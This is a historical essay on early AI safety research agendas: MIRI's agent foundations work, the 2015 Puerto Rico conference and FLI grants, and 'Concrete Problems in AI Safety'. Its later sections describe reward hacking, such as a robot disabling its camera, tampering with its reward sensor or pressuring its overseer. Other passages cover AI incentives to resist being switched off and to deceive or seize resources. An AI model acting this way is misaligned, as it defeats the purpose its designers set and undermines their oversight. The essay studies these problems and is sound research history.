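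Exact copies are the easy case. The other program might instead be the same procedure in a different programming language, or it might match the agent's choice only 98 per cent of the time. If the agent can treat the 98 per cent as holding whichever way it chooses, cooperating earns $1.96 on average (0.98 × $2) and defecting earns $1.04 (0.98 × $1 + 0.02 × $3). This calculation assumes that the agent already has the 98 per cent figure and is justified in using it. The unsolved problem is how an agent should work out from two pieces of code how closely their choices depend on each other. To do so, the agent also needs a way to handle logical uncertainty, because it is reasoning about a calculation it has not finished.

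Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and two others had solved a restricted version. Their programs could read each other's code and acted on what they could prove. Roughly, one such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two programs of this kind cooperate even if their code differs, and a program that always defects cannot exploit them.

Soares and Fallenstein thought the problem would matter in practice because an advanced system would deal with people and machines that base their actions on predictions of what it will do. They accepted that a flawed decision theory might be good enough to build a smarter-than-human machine, but they worried that such a machine could act badly even if its goals were good.

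### Four tests for a problem

Soares and Fallenstein gave four tests for including a problem:

- **Tractable:** it contains concrete open questions on which researchers can make progress immediately.
- **Uncrowded:** few people are working on it, and ordinary AI research may not solve it.
- **Focused:** a solution would help people to build aligned systems in particular, and not just more intelligent ones.
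- **Unsafe to delegate:** people cannot safely leave it to later AI systems. Soares and Fallenstein expected smarter-than-human machines to do much of the later research, so they wanted to concentrate on what had to come before.

They discussed only some of the results for particular problems. The table below fills in the rest from their definitions.

| Test | Logical uncertainty | Program verification | Computer vision |
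|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable | Yes, in simplified models | Yes | Yes |
| Uncrowded | Mostly | No | No |
| Focused | Disputed | Partly | No |
| Unsafe to delegate | Yes, on their argument | Partly | No |

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Soares and Fallenstein called it "absolutely crucial" for very reliable software but left it out of the agenda, mainly because many people were already studying it. It may also fail the delegation test, at least in part. In a 2013 discussion of the institute's strategy, Yudkowsky said that if a system only needs a valid proof, it hardly matters what produced the proof, as long as the producer cannot break out and do harm.

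Whether a field is uncrowded is an imperfect test, because a busy field may still neglect the part that matters. Soares and Fallenstein themselves noted that verifying that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement is quite different from verifying an artificial general that runs a whole war. They put some of the harder problem back into the agenda under Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can check a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

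Computer vision fails more clearly. Thousands of people worked on it, better vision helps any AI system, and a capable machine would have reason to improve its own vision.

Logical uncertainty does worst on focus. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that some readers thought it sounded like general AI theory, and that progress might make it easier to build intelligent systems of any kind. They replied that it would help alignment more, because engineers can build a capable machine from rules of thumb that nobody understands, but would have no good grounds for trusting it. On delegation, they compared the problem with probability theory. People who understand the theory can ask a machine for faster ways to approximate it, but before the theory existed, nobody could have explained to a machine what a good way of revising beliefs was.

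The first version of the agenda gives these reasons at the end, after all six topics, and lists delegation first. A revised version puts the four tests in the introduction and lists tractability first. The institute later renamed the agenda to distinguish it from a second one, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In this version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) also assessed their own topics. They wrote that the topics were certainly uncrowded and seemed open to early progress, but that it was "less clear whether they can be fully solved".

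The revision is more cautious elsewhere too. The first version said it was crucial "that the theory come first", while the second called only for certain theoretical insights. A section headed "What If This Work is Irrelevant?" shrank to a sentence. But the six topics and the problems under them did not change. Yudkowsky had been working on several of these problems for years, which suggests that they were not chosen by applying the four tests, although the revision could easily give that impression. Tractability is the exception, because the institute had tested for it at the workshops.

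### Tractable for whom?

The workshops showed what their particular participants could do, and a group of statisticians or roboticists might have produced a different list.

The institute heard this objection before it published the agenda. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with three outsiders, listed in the transcript (MIRI 2014) as Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Muehlhauser said that one reason to do technical work was that it could attract exceptionally intelligent people. Steinhardt answered that people have different skills, and that he was not sure mathematicians had the best ones for this problem. He and Amodei took the risks of AI seriously but came from other disciplines. In 2016 they helped write *Concrete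 Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a very different agenda, as one would expect if training influences which problems people choose.

Soares is a partial counterexample, because he learned the mathematics to work on the problems, but others had already defined the programme he was joining. Muehlhauser found earlier related work in fields including economics, philosophy and computer science for every problem Yudkowsky had described, which is some evidence that the problems also interested people outside the institute's circle.

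Fewer outsiders took up the problems than he had hoped. MIRI reported that contact with the research programme led to less independent work than expected. The most common complaint from the strong researchers Muehlhauser approached was that the institute's writing was not formal or clear enough. In a January 2014 conversation summarised by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt told him that cultural distance was perhaps a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the ideas. Steinhardt would have introduced the subject through poorly engineered software and society's growing reliance on it.

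The agenda's problems were therefore do-able in Fujimura's sense, but only for a small group. Its members had the necessary techniques, a week-long workshop cost only about $5,000, and the donors were satisfied. Academic mathematicians and computer scientists, whom the institute had hoped to win over under its 2013 strategy, were harder to satisfy.

### Does the theory have to come first?

Soares and Fallenstein's main argument for theory starts from the limits of testing. They describe an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm met this goal in a way nobody had foreseen, by turning the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A smarter-than-human system would find many more unforeseen solutions, including some that never appeared in testing,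 so its designers would need to understand why it should behave well in new situations.

That understanding consists of an exact statement of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why the system solves it. Researchers can start on the statement at once, but the explanation has to wait until the system exists. Soares and Fallenstein used chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but knowing the ideal solution lets programmers see what their shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that inventions often come before the theory that explains them, but they thought that order was too dangerous where mistakes could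 cost lives.

The theory may not fit the systems people build. Muehlhauser himself said in the October 2013 conversation that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing safety results to whichever project was close to success. He expected them to help only a project that had taken safety seriously from the start. The value of the mathematics therefore depended on the leading developers choosing an unusual design, or on the institute or its allies building the system.

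Steinhardt thought there was more of a sliding scale. Building safety in from the beginning might need the least technical work but would take far more persuasion. With more technical work, developers could add safety later. Amodei asked about a neural-network vision system whose inner workings nobody understood. He doubted that it would necessarily make an AI dangerous, since the AI might come to understand the vision system's limits for itself. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about learned vision, but he worried about the parts of a system that choose actions and rewrite its code, where one error could permanently change its purpose.

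The objection has become stronger with time. Developers of today's leading systems train large neural networks on data and do not write out a decision procedure. A correct decision theory would specify what sort of reasoning they should want from a network, but not how to produce it or check for it. The chess analogy fails here because chess programmers wrote Shannon's search into their programs themselves. The theory could still help to identify bad reasoning, and the institute maintained that the problems it studied applied to any sufficiently advanced reasoner, however people built it.

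Soares and Fallenstein also had a reply that did not depend on the theory fitting. They wrote that all early work risks being irrelevant, and that leaving everything to the last minute would be worse. This is a good reason to start early on something, but it does not help anyone choose between logical uncertainty and, say, the study of how neural networks fail.

### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

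In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the institute published a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It focused on machine learning, which was then advancing rapidly, and cited recent successes in describing images, playing Atari games and beating a champion at the board game Go. According to the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), the institute had been discussing since 2015 whether to run several research programmes at once.

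The new agenda kept two of the three challenges from 2014, specifying goals and tolerating errors, and left out the design of highly reliable agents, which had accounted for four of the earlier agenda's six topics. Three of its eight problems were about learning from people: noticing when the training examples leave a question open, imitating humans safely, and helping a human supervisor judge what a system has done. Two were about defining the goal, so that a system pursues a real result instead of a high score and avoids strange cases that technically count as success. The other three were about restraint: limiting side effects, stopping when a result is good enough, and removing the incentive to deceive people or seize resources.

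Taylor and colleagues illustrated the problem of ambiguous examples with a well-known parable. An army trains a program to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it seems to work very well. But all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the program has learned to detect the weather. A safer program would detect that its examples support two explanations and ask a person about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day.

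Jessica Taylor, who led the project, described one way to do this in a talk that the institute published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The program keeps every model that has fitted the examples so far and compares their predictions on each new case. If the predictions agree closely, it gives an answer. If they differ by more than a set amount, it refers the case to a human and discards the models that did badly. With a small, finite set of models, the program can be accurate with high probability while referring only a limited number of cases. But this guarantee holds only if one of the models is correct, which is unlikely for anything as complicated as the real world.

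Taylor stated three assumptions behind the programme: that future AI would resemble current machine learning, that general AI might arrive within a couple of decades, and that it would be a good idea to build systems that carry out limited tasks. She was not confident that all three were true, but thought them plausible enough to deserve attention.

The second agenda suggests that "tractable" in the first meant tractable with the methods then available. In 2014 the institute had found most of its tractable questions in the design of reliable agents. Two years later, a team there started from machine learning and filled a whole agenda from the other two challenges, although the underlying worry had hardly changed. New people with new interests don't fully explain the shift, since Yudkowsky co-wrote the new agenda, as did Patrick LaVictoire, who had worked on the program that cooperates by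 proof.

### Later results and the move to policy

The older programme produced its best-known result in the same year. *Logical Induction* (2016) set out a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. It is far too slow for practical use, but it answered much of Soares and Fallenstein's question about logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that obtained outside reviews of the institute's research in 2016, eventually became its largest donor. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $15.9 million from the foundation as of April 2026.

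Progress after that is harder to judge from outside, because in 2018 Soares, by then executive director, announced that the institute would keep the results of some newer lines of research private by default. In December 2020 the institute told supporters that this newer work had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. This assessment did not cover agent foundations, which other staff had continued to study.

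In 2024 the institute put communications and policy ahead of research. Its leaders had come to think that technical work was very unlikely to succeed before developers built dangerously capable systems. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* made international cooperation to halt AI progress a priority. One reader asked how confident the institute was that an organization devoted to foundational research could influence policy.

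The institute's call to stop building superhuman AI was largely consistent with its 2014 agenda. It still held that the theory had to come first, but it had given up hope of finishing the theory in time.

Funders do not seem to have pushed the institute into the change. As in 2013, it chose its direction first and donors supported it afterwards. It ran no fundraisers between 2019 and December 2025, by which time it had long since adopted the new strategy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the December fundraiser raised $3.4 million towards a goal of $6 million. Early in 2026 the institute received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

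Agent foundations research continues elsewhere on a small scale. Alex Altair, who wrote one of the institute's first formal papers on decision theory in 2013, now runs a small research group called Dovetail. He told Transformer that when choosing people for the group, he found applicants he already knew much easier to assess than strangers.

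## The Puerto Rico conference and the first grants for AI safety, 2015

In January 2015, a few weeks after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its mathematical agenda, five of its staff joined 72 other people at a conference in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation founded in 2014, hosted the meeting. It led to an open letter, a long list of research topics and a $10 million gift from Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla. FLI used the money to run a grant competition. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the competition was the first explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

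### Who went to Puerto Rico

The conference programme, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), contains short biographies of all 77 people. By main affiliation, 35 worked or studied at universities, 24 worked for companies or investment firms, 14 belonged to organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, and four fit none of these groups. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind accounted for 11 people, as many as MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute together.

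About 30 people did research in AI or a related area of computer science without belonging to a safety institute. They included Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and Ilya Sutskever, who worked on neural networks at Google. Five specialised in economics or business, at least six in philosophy or ethics, and two were law professors. None of the biographies mentions research on discrimination by software or describes a sociologist.

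The conference drew a wider mix of people than earlier meetings had. Attendees included Wendell Wallach, who had remarked in 2009 that nobody from machine ethics was on the AAAI panel on long-term AI futures; Bart Selman, who had co-chaired that panel; and Bill Hibbard, whose paper the organisers of the 2005 machine ethics symposium had rejected.

FLI's founders had little background in AI. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre were physicists, Meia Chita-Tegmark studied developmental psychology, Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics, and Jaan Tallinn had helped build Skype. They could hardly have written a detailed research agenda themselves, so they depended on the people they invited.

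### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is four paragraphs long. Its signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily and recommended more research on making capable systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that the systems do what people want. They did not mention superintelligence or human extinction. They referred readers to an attached document for specific research topics.

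More than 8,000 people eventually signed the open letter, including Stephen Hawking, most of MIRI's best-known researchers, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Signing it did not commit anyone to a view about which problems mattered most or how dangerous AI might become, which helps explain why people with such different interests signed.

Musk gave the letter as his reason for donating. The Future of Life Institute's grant announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers considered safety important and that he agreed with them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Musk advised, reported the gift on 15 January and wrote that most of the money would go to technical research on AI (CSER, 2015). The list of topics was attached to the letter, so it seems to have preceded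 the gift. However, FLI was still revising the list after the gift, and the version it issued with the call for proposals is dated 23 January.

### From self-driving cars to superintelligence

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark drafted that version, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. At least 17 others contributed or commented. The three published a revised text in *AI Magazine* later that year and also released it online as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016).

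Russell and his co-authors divided the topics into short-term and long-term ones. The first short-term topic was economics. They asked which jobs machines would take over and in what order, how that would affect wages, and whether policies such as a basic income would help. Labour economists already studied such questions. Under law and ethics, they asked who should be liable for accidents involving self-driving cars. If the cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, they wrote, the makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They also asked whether governments should ban autonomous weapons, how much privacy people can keep when software interprets camera footage and emails, and what duties computer scientists have.

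The third short-term topic, robustness, has four parts, and all four return in the long-term half of the document.

| Part | Short-term question | Existing specialty | Long-term question | Earlier work on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Can designers prove that a system meets its specification? | Formal methods, control theory | Can they still do so if the system rewrites itself? | I. J. Good, MIRI |
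| Validity | Can a system meet its specification and still do harm? | Software engineering, machine ethics | How can a powerful system learn what people value? | Russell, Bostrom, MIRI |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate the system? | Computer security | Can people contain a system that may itself cause harm? | Roman Yampolskiy, Bostrom |
| Control | How can a person take over from the system? | Research on people working with automation | How can people switch off a system that has a reason to resist? | Steve Omohundro, Bostrom, MIRI |

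The form of a typical proof shows how verification differs from validity. Russell and colleagues describe such a proof as showing that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For example, a designer might prove that a car always stops before it hits an obstacle (ψ), provided the road is dry (φ). The proof is still correct when the road is wet, but it no longer guarantees that the car will stop in time.

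The requirement itself may also be wrong. In an example from Russell's textbook, the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner tell it to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up. The designers should have specified a clean floor. They cannot find this mistake with a proof, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to compare the specification with.

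Verification is harder still for systems that learn. The usual statistical guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned program's error will be at most ε. These guarantees mostly assume that new cases come independently from the same source as the training examples, and even then a useful guarantee can require an impractical number of examples.

The long-term half clearly shows the influence of the earlier safety groups. Russell and colleagues cite six MIRI technical reports from 2014, all in this part. Logical uncertainty, decision theory for agents whose choices are correlated, and reasoning by agents that are part of their own environment all come from MIRI's agenda, as does the problem of a system that tries to verify its successor. Gödel proved that no sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can prove its own consistency, so a program cannot simply prove that a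 successor using the same logic will reason reliably.

At the Singularity Institute's 2007 conference, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro introduced the argument that most goals give a system an incentive to avoid being switched off. By 2015, MIRI had begun work on "corrigible" systems, which would lack that incentive.

Other long-term topics came from universities. Russell had proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and works out what that person wants, instead of learning how to behave from a reward. Russell and Eric Horvitz, the founder of the AAAI panel, had also long studied how to make good decisions with limited computing time.

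Russell and colleagues justified the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. To show that experts can be too dismissive, they recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance comparison supports spending something, but an insurance policy pays out if the house burns down, whereas research done decades early may turn out to be useless.

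### Whose subjects were they?

The list closely reflects the guests' specialties. Conference guests wrote or co-wrote at least 30 of the roughly 85 works that Russell and colleagues cite. These include work by the law professor David Vladeck on liability for self-driving cars, the ethicist Heather Roff on human control of weapons, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee on automation and jobs. This is good evidence that training shaped the list, though it was the training of several dozen guests rather than a few founders. FLI may also have invited some of these people because it already wanted their subjects on the list.

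Several of the subjects now belong to AI ethics, including privacy, legal responsibility and the effect of automation on inequality. Russell and colleagues wrote that losses of income from automation might fall unequally by race, class and gender. But they did not ask whether a program that assesses borrowers or defendants treats one group worse than another, the question that became central to the fairness workshops. Nothing in the document suggests that they considered this question and rejected it. Nobody at the conference appears to have worked on it, which is enough to explain the omission.

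### The 37 grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered about $6 million of Musk's money in a first round of grants, according to the call for proposals reproduced in its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). Researchers could ask for $100,000 to $500,000 for a project, or up to $1.5 million for a centre on AI policy. FLI expected to spend very roughly half the money on computer science, 20 per cent on policy, 15 per cent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent on education.

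Nearly 300 teams or individuals applied by 1 March. At the start of July, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. The total exceeded the original budget because Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 after deciding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. A later FLI page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million and does not explain the difference.

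The published summaries allow a rough sorting by topic, though some projects would fit under two headings.

| Topic | Grants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what people want | 5 | Owain Evans: inferring preferences from people who procrastinate and plan badly |
| Coping with error and unfamiliar situations | 5 | Thomas Dietterich: systems that notice events their designers never anticipated |
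| Goals and oversight of very advanced systems | 5 | Benja Fallenstein of MIRI: simple models of agents that accept correction |
| Forecasting and research strategy | 4 | Katja Grace: estimating when computers will match the brain's processing power |
| Building moral principles into machines | 3 | Vincent Conitzer: weighing rights, promises and motives as well as consequences |
| Economics and finance | 3 | Michael Wellman: whether trading programs could destabilise markets |
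| Law, weapons and research ethics | 3 | Peter Asaro: liability for harm done by autonomous systems |
| Proving software correct | 2 | André Platzer: verifying AI that controls cars and aircraft |
| Security and explanation | 2 | Manuela Veloso: robots that can explain their actions |
| AI policy centre | 1 | Nick Bostrom: a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre |
| Conferences and education | 4 | Moshe Vardi: a one-day meeting in Washington on the future of work |

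Twenty-two of the 37 grants were mainly for technical work. The policy centre received $1.5 million, about 21 per cent of the $7 million and very close to FLI's forecast. The conference and education grants came to about $449,000, or 6 per cent, less than half the share FLI expected. The remaining $5 million or so went to 32 research projects, an average of roughly $160,000 each.

Some of the work was close to what the earlier groups had wanted. The AAAI panel had recommended technical research on how likely an intelligence explosion was, and Selman, its co-chair, now had a grant to use complexity theory to study how far machine intelligence could grow. Russell's project dealt with a difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning. A machine that infers what people want only from what they achieve might conclude that they do not mind cancer, since they have not cured it, so it has to allow for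 the limits of human ability.

Of the 37 grant holders, 14 had been in Puerto Rico, and six had written the priorities document or commented on it. Insiders therefore seem to have had an advantage, but this does not prove favouritism, because FLI had invited experts in the subjects it then funded. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, but Open Philanthropy later reported that some applicants worried about who sat on the review panel. It also disclosed friendships and working relationships between its own staff and several applicants.

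Open Philanthropy directly affected which projects won grants. Dario Amodei, one of its advisers, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that seemed likely to fail in the first round. Ten advanced, and four received grants. About eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute.

### How the rules favoured small projects

The call had invited requests of up to $500,000, but during the competition FLI urged applicants to do whatever they could to lower their budgets. In an email that Open Philanthropy quotes, FLI told them to expect a much higher success rate at $250,000 than at $500,000, and a still higher rate at $100,000. It explained that there were many good proposals, so reviewers would have an incentive to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones.

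FLI also capped overheads, the part of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration, at 15 per cent. The cap left more of each dollar for research, and FLI pointed out that a $250,000 FLI grant would go as far as a significantly larger US federal grant. But some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate the limit with their universities.

The third constraint was that the terms of Musk's gift required FLI to spend $2 million a year for three years. If every chosen project had lasted one year, the panel could have awarded only $2 million of the $6 million. Open Philanthropy's contribution made it easier to include shorter projects, and its programme officer, Howie Lempel, helped to rework the budgets of about ten others, sometimes by spreading the money over more years. FLI then paid even the three-year grants one year at a time, which made it harder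 for researchers to plan and hire.

The grants were modest for a university laboratory. Open Philanthropy later noted with surprise that many of the three-year projects had averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. Grants of this size went further at a very small organisation. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the $49,310 granted to her project, AI Impacts, was most of what it needed to keep a part-time researcher until September 2016.

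In August 2015 Open Philanthropy thought that long proposals, limited funds and pressure to cut budgets had made applying less worthwhile. It suggested that this might be one reason why strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and might partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the subjects. This was an informed guess, because Open Philanthropy had not been able to ask the teams why they withdrew.

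The grants fit that description. Only two of the 32 research summaries mention deep learning: Fuxin Li's, on predicting when an image-recognition network will be wrong, and Kaj Sotala's, on whether such networks can learn moral concepts. Hostility from deep learning's leaders probably doesn't explain this, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had all signed the letter.

Budgets were probably not the only cause. The priorities document by Russell and colleagues mentioned neural networks just once, in a sentence about verification, so a reader would not have guessed that deep learning was especially welcome. FLI wanted to fund work that government agencies and companies would not, and technology companies were already investing heavily in deep learning. In its answers to applicants, FLI's *An International Request for Proposals* also ruled out expensive equipment and computing facilities. Neither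 FLI nor Open Philanthropy has published the number of applications on each topic, so it is impossible to tell whether few deep learning researchers applied or many applied and were rejected.

### Priorities or respectability?

Despite its title, the priorities document does not rank its topics. Russell and colleagues called them examples and warned that the list was not exhaustive. FLI told applicants that any project to make AI more robust or beneficial was eligible, even if its topic was not listed. Researchers choosing between the Puerto Rico topics had nothing like the four tests that Soares and Fallenstein had used to decide what to leave out of MIRI's agenda.

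Open Philanthropy supported this breadth, arguing that AI safety was too young for anyone to know which directions would matter once AI became powerful, so it made sense to fund people from many backgrounds. It also wanted good applicants to succeed so that they would not lose interest in the subject. That second reason is field-building, meaning spending to increase the number of people who work on a subject. Field-building can justify a grant even if the project fails.

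FLI stated one preference in the call, for work that would still be useful if AI came to greatly exceed current abilities, including near-term projects that were a first step towards such work. This may have helped projects such as Fallenstein's and discouraged purely short-term ones, but most areas of computer science could still qualify.

There is stronger evidence that the programme made AI safety more respectable. The new grants came to about $2.3 million a year, slightly more than the combined annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put at about $1 million each. Much of the money went to established professors who had previously worked on other things. Among the grant holders, Dietterich was president of AAAI and Francesca Rossi was president of the main international AI conference. In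 February 2016 Dietterich made robust AI the subject of his presidential address to AAAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's programme archive.

An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy reported this a year and a half after the grants began. It also counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grant holders had organised or attended, though these totals give little idea of whether anyone had solved an important problem.

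Respectability brought a risk that researchers would present their existing work as AI safety. FLI had warned applicants against "fishing for money" in this way and said it would not fund such proposals. Open Philanthropy nevertheless became more concerned that some researchers were doing what they would have done anyway. It named no one, and the public summaries are not enough to tell whether it was right. Platzer, for instance, said openly that he would extend a verification tool he had already built. That could be relabelling, or it could be what FLI had hoped for when it invited specialists to apply their methods to AI. Dewey, who had helped run the competition and later joined Open Philanthropy, thought 13 of the 37 projects were especially promising for the field or worth considering for direct funding, though he had not studied them in depth.

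FLI had always planned to narrow the programme by spending the remaining $4 million on whichever areas turned out best. It did so in the second round three years later, when its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* concentrated on technical research. By then other groups had published much more selective lists, so FLI could draw on those as well as the results of the first 37 grants.

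## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the turn to machine learning, 2016

Few of the first AI safety grants went to people who worked on deep learning. In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for that audience. The paper described five problems that they thought researchers could start testing at once, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

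### The authors and their audiences

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, then a new research laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. Amodei had come from biophysics but since worked on neural networks for speech, vision and language at Baidu and Google. Olah was known for visualising neural networks and explaining machine learning to a wide audience. Schulman had developed a widely used reinforcement learning method.

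Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano already knew the older safety groups from their dealings with MIRI. Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy on the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition, and a grant from it supported Christiano's work.

Two months later, Conn (2016) published an interview in *Transcript* in which Amodei explained why he wanted to write the paper. He had noticed that neural networks could be almost as accurate as people and still fail unpredictably. If he trained a speech recogniser on Americans without strong accents speaking in quiet rooms, it performed terribly on accented or noisy speech. Machine-learning researchers had studied such failures, but in scattered papers on particular applications. Amodei found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work on smarter-than-human machines thought-provoking, but preferred for the time being to stick to the kinds of system people were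 already building. He wanted to fill the gap between their work and the scattered papers with a survey of existing research and an agenda for what should come next.

Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". He nevertheless described the five problems as long-term questions that were minor at the time. Amodei emphasized current systems more. People could therefore treat the list as sensible engineering if they doubted that superintelligence was worth worrying about, or as a first step if they feared it. Amodei said that if an extremely powerful system had these problems, the result would be the kind of scenario Bostrom described.

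Amodei said that both groups welcomed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He was especially pleased that Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, told a reporter that the right people were asking the right questions. Amodei thought that much of the doubt came from vagueness about how anyone could work on the subject. He said in the interview that Conn published that the paper posed the problems so that a researcher could "sit down and write a paper" on them.

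### Five ways for a cleaning robot to fail

Amodei and colleagues focused on accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer had a task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where the process of building the system went wrong. The designer may write the wrong objective function, which is the formula that scores the system's behaviour and so defines its goal. Or the function may be good, but applying it often takes too many resources, or the system has not yet learned enough to act on it.

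| Source of the failure | Problem | What the robot might do | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because the direct route is faster | Have an agent move a block through a simulated room full of vases, without telling it to avoid them |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | Give an agent a way to distort its own view of a simulated world |
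| Objective too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it cannot ask about every object | Show an agent its reward in only 10 per cent of practice runs |
| Too little learning | Safe exploration | Push a wet mop into an electrical socket to find out what happens | Build a set of simulated worlds whose dangers a clever agent could predict |
| Too little learning | Distributional shift | Use factory chemicals in an office | Train a speech recogniser that can tell when noise or an accent is making it unreliable |

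Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. It often happens because designers reward a sign of success instead of success itself. A robot that cleans well might normally use a lot of bleach, but if its designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A more capable system might tamper with the sensor that records its reward or pressure the person who awards it.

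Soares and Fallenstein had used the story of a circuit that became a radio to argue that theory must come first. Amodei and colleagues retold the story but proposed experiments that would provoke reward hacking and test remedies. They wrote that most work on the problem had been theoretical.

Scalable oversight addresses the limited time people have to evaluate an AI system's behaviour. The best measure of a cleaning robot might be how happy the office's occupants would be after inspecting its work for several hours. Nobody can do that after every practice run, so the designers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The research problem is to combine a few careful judgements with many quick ones, so that the robot learns when the quick ones are reliable.

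The problem of safe exploration arises because a system that learns by trial and error may try harmful actions. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but that approach works only when they can list the dangers in advance. A system that runs a power grid could fail in far more ways, so its dangers are harder to list.

Distributional shift is a difference between the examples a system is trained on and the cases it handles in use. Suppose 90 per cent of a speech recogniser's training recordings are quiet, and it gets 5 per cent of words wrong in quiet recordings and 40 per cent in noisy ones. Its average error in training is 8.5 per cent. If half the recordings in use are noisy, the error rises to 22.5 per cent. Engineers can predict this from the training data by weighting each noisy recording by 5 (0.5 ÷ 0.1) and each quiet one by about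 0.56 (0.5 ÷ 0.9). But this method assumes that only the mix of recordings has changed and that the correct transcription of any given recording is still the same. Engineers cannot test that assumption without labelled examples from the new setting, so the system might fail without anyone noticing.

### A penalty for disturbing the room

A natural remedy for side effects is to subtract a penalty for changing the surroundings:

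score = reward − λ × disturbance

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Amodei and colleagues discussed such penalties without giving figures, so the numbers here are invented. A robot has to carry a box across a room. The direct route earns 10 points but breaks a vase, and the longer route earns 8 because it takes more time. Moving the box counts as 1 unit of disturbance and breaking the vase as 4.

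| Plan | Reward | Disturbance | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.25 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight and break the vase | 10 | 5 | **10** | **8.75** | 5 | −40 |
| Go round the vase | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7.75 | **7** | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

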